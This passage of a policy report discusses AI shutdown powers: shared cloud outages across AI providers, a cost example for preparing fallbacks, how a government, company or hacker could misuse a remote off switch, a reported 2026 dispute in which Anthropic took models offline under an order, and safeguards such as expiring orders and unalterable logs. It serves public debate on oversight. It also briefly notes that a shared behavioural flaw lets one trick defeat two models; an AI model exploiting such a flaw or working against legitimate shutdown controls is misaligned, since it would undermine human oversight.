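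A second AI may also fail at the same time as the first. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same day because they shared cloud infrastructure. The source is a business newsletter, but customers can check whether their own suppliers share infrastructure by asking each one where its models run. Two models may also share a fault in their behaviour, so that the same trick works on both.

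Suppose the payments company's second supplier fails in half of all withdrawals. Preparation then saves $10 million when the supplier works and $3 million, from the drills alone, when it fails. The average saving per withdrawal falls to $6.5 million, so preparation pays only if the chance of a withdrawal is above about 15% a year. For its most urgent checks, the company should also keep a fallback that uses no AI.

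### Misuse of the power to switch AI off

Someone with bad motives could also use a fast off switch. Shortly before an election, a government could disable an AI that its opponents rely on, or it could threaten a shutdown to win a dispute with the AI company. The company could threaten its customers in the same way, and a hacker might take over the controls. A remote switch that reaches every data center is particularly dangerous if one stolen password can operate it.

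Anthropic accepted during the June dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe AI. But it wanted a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts, and said the order against it fell short, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company had an interest in the outcome, but the problem it raised is real, because outsiders can't tell a justified order from an abusive one if officials keep their reasons secret.

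Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that controlling a few important inputs early would be less intrusive than trying to control dangerous AI after it has spread. They may be right, but a government could still abuse the early controls.

Some safeguards would not slow a justified order. An order could take effect at once but expire after two weeks unless a court renewed it. Officials could be required to give the court their full evidence and publish as much of it as they safely can. The system could record every use of the switch in a log that its operators can't alter.

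Fallbacks also reduce the harm from a wrongful shutdown as much as from a justified one. But officials might then order shutdowns more casually, since fewer people would suffer and complain. A law could discourage this by making the government pay customers' losses when a court finds that an order had no reasonable basis. The government would owe nothing if officials acted on good evidence and turned out to be wrong, so they would have less reason to hesitate in a real emergency.
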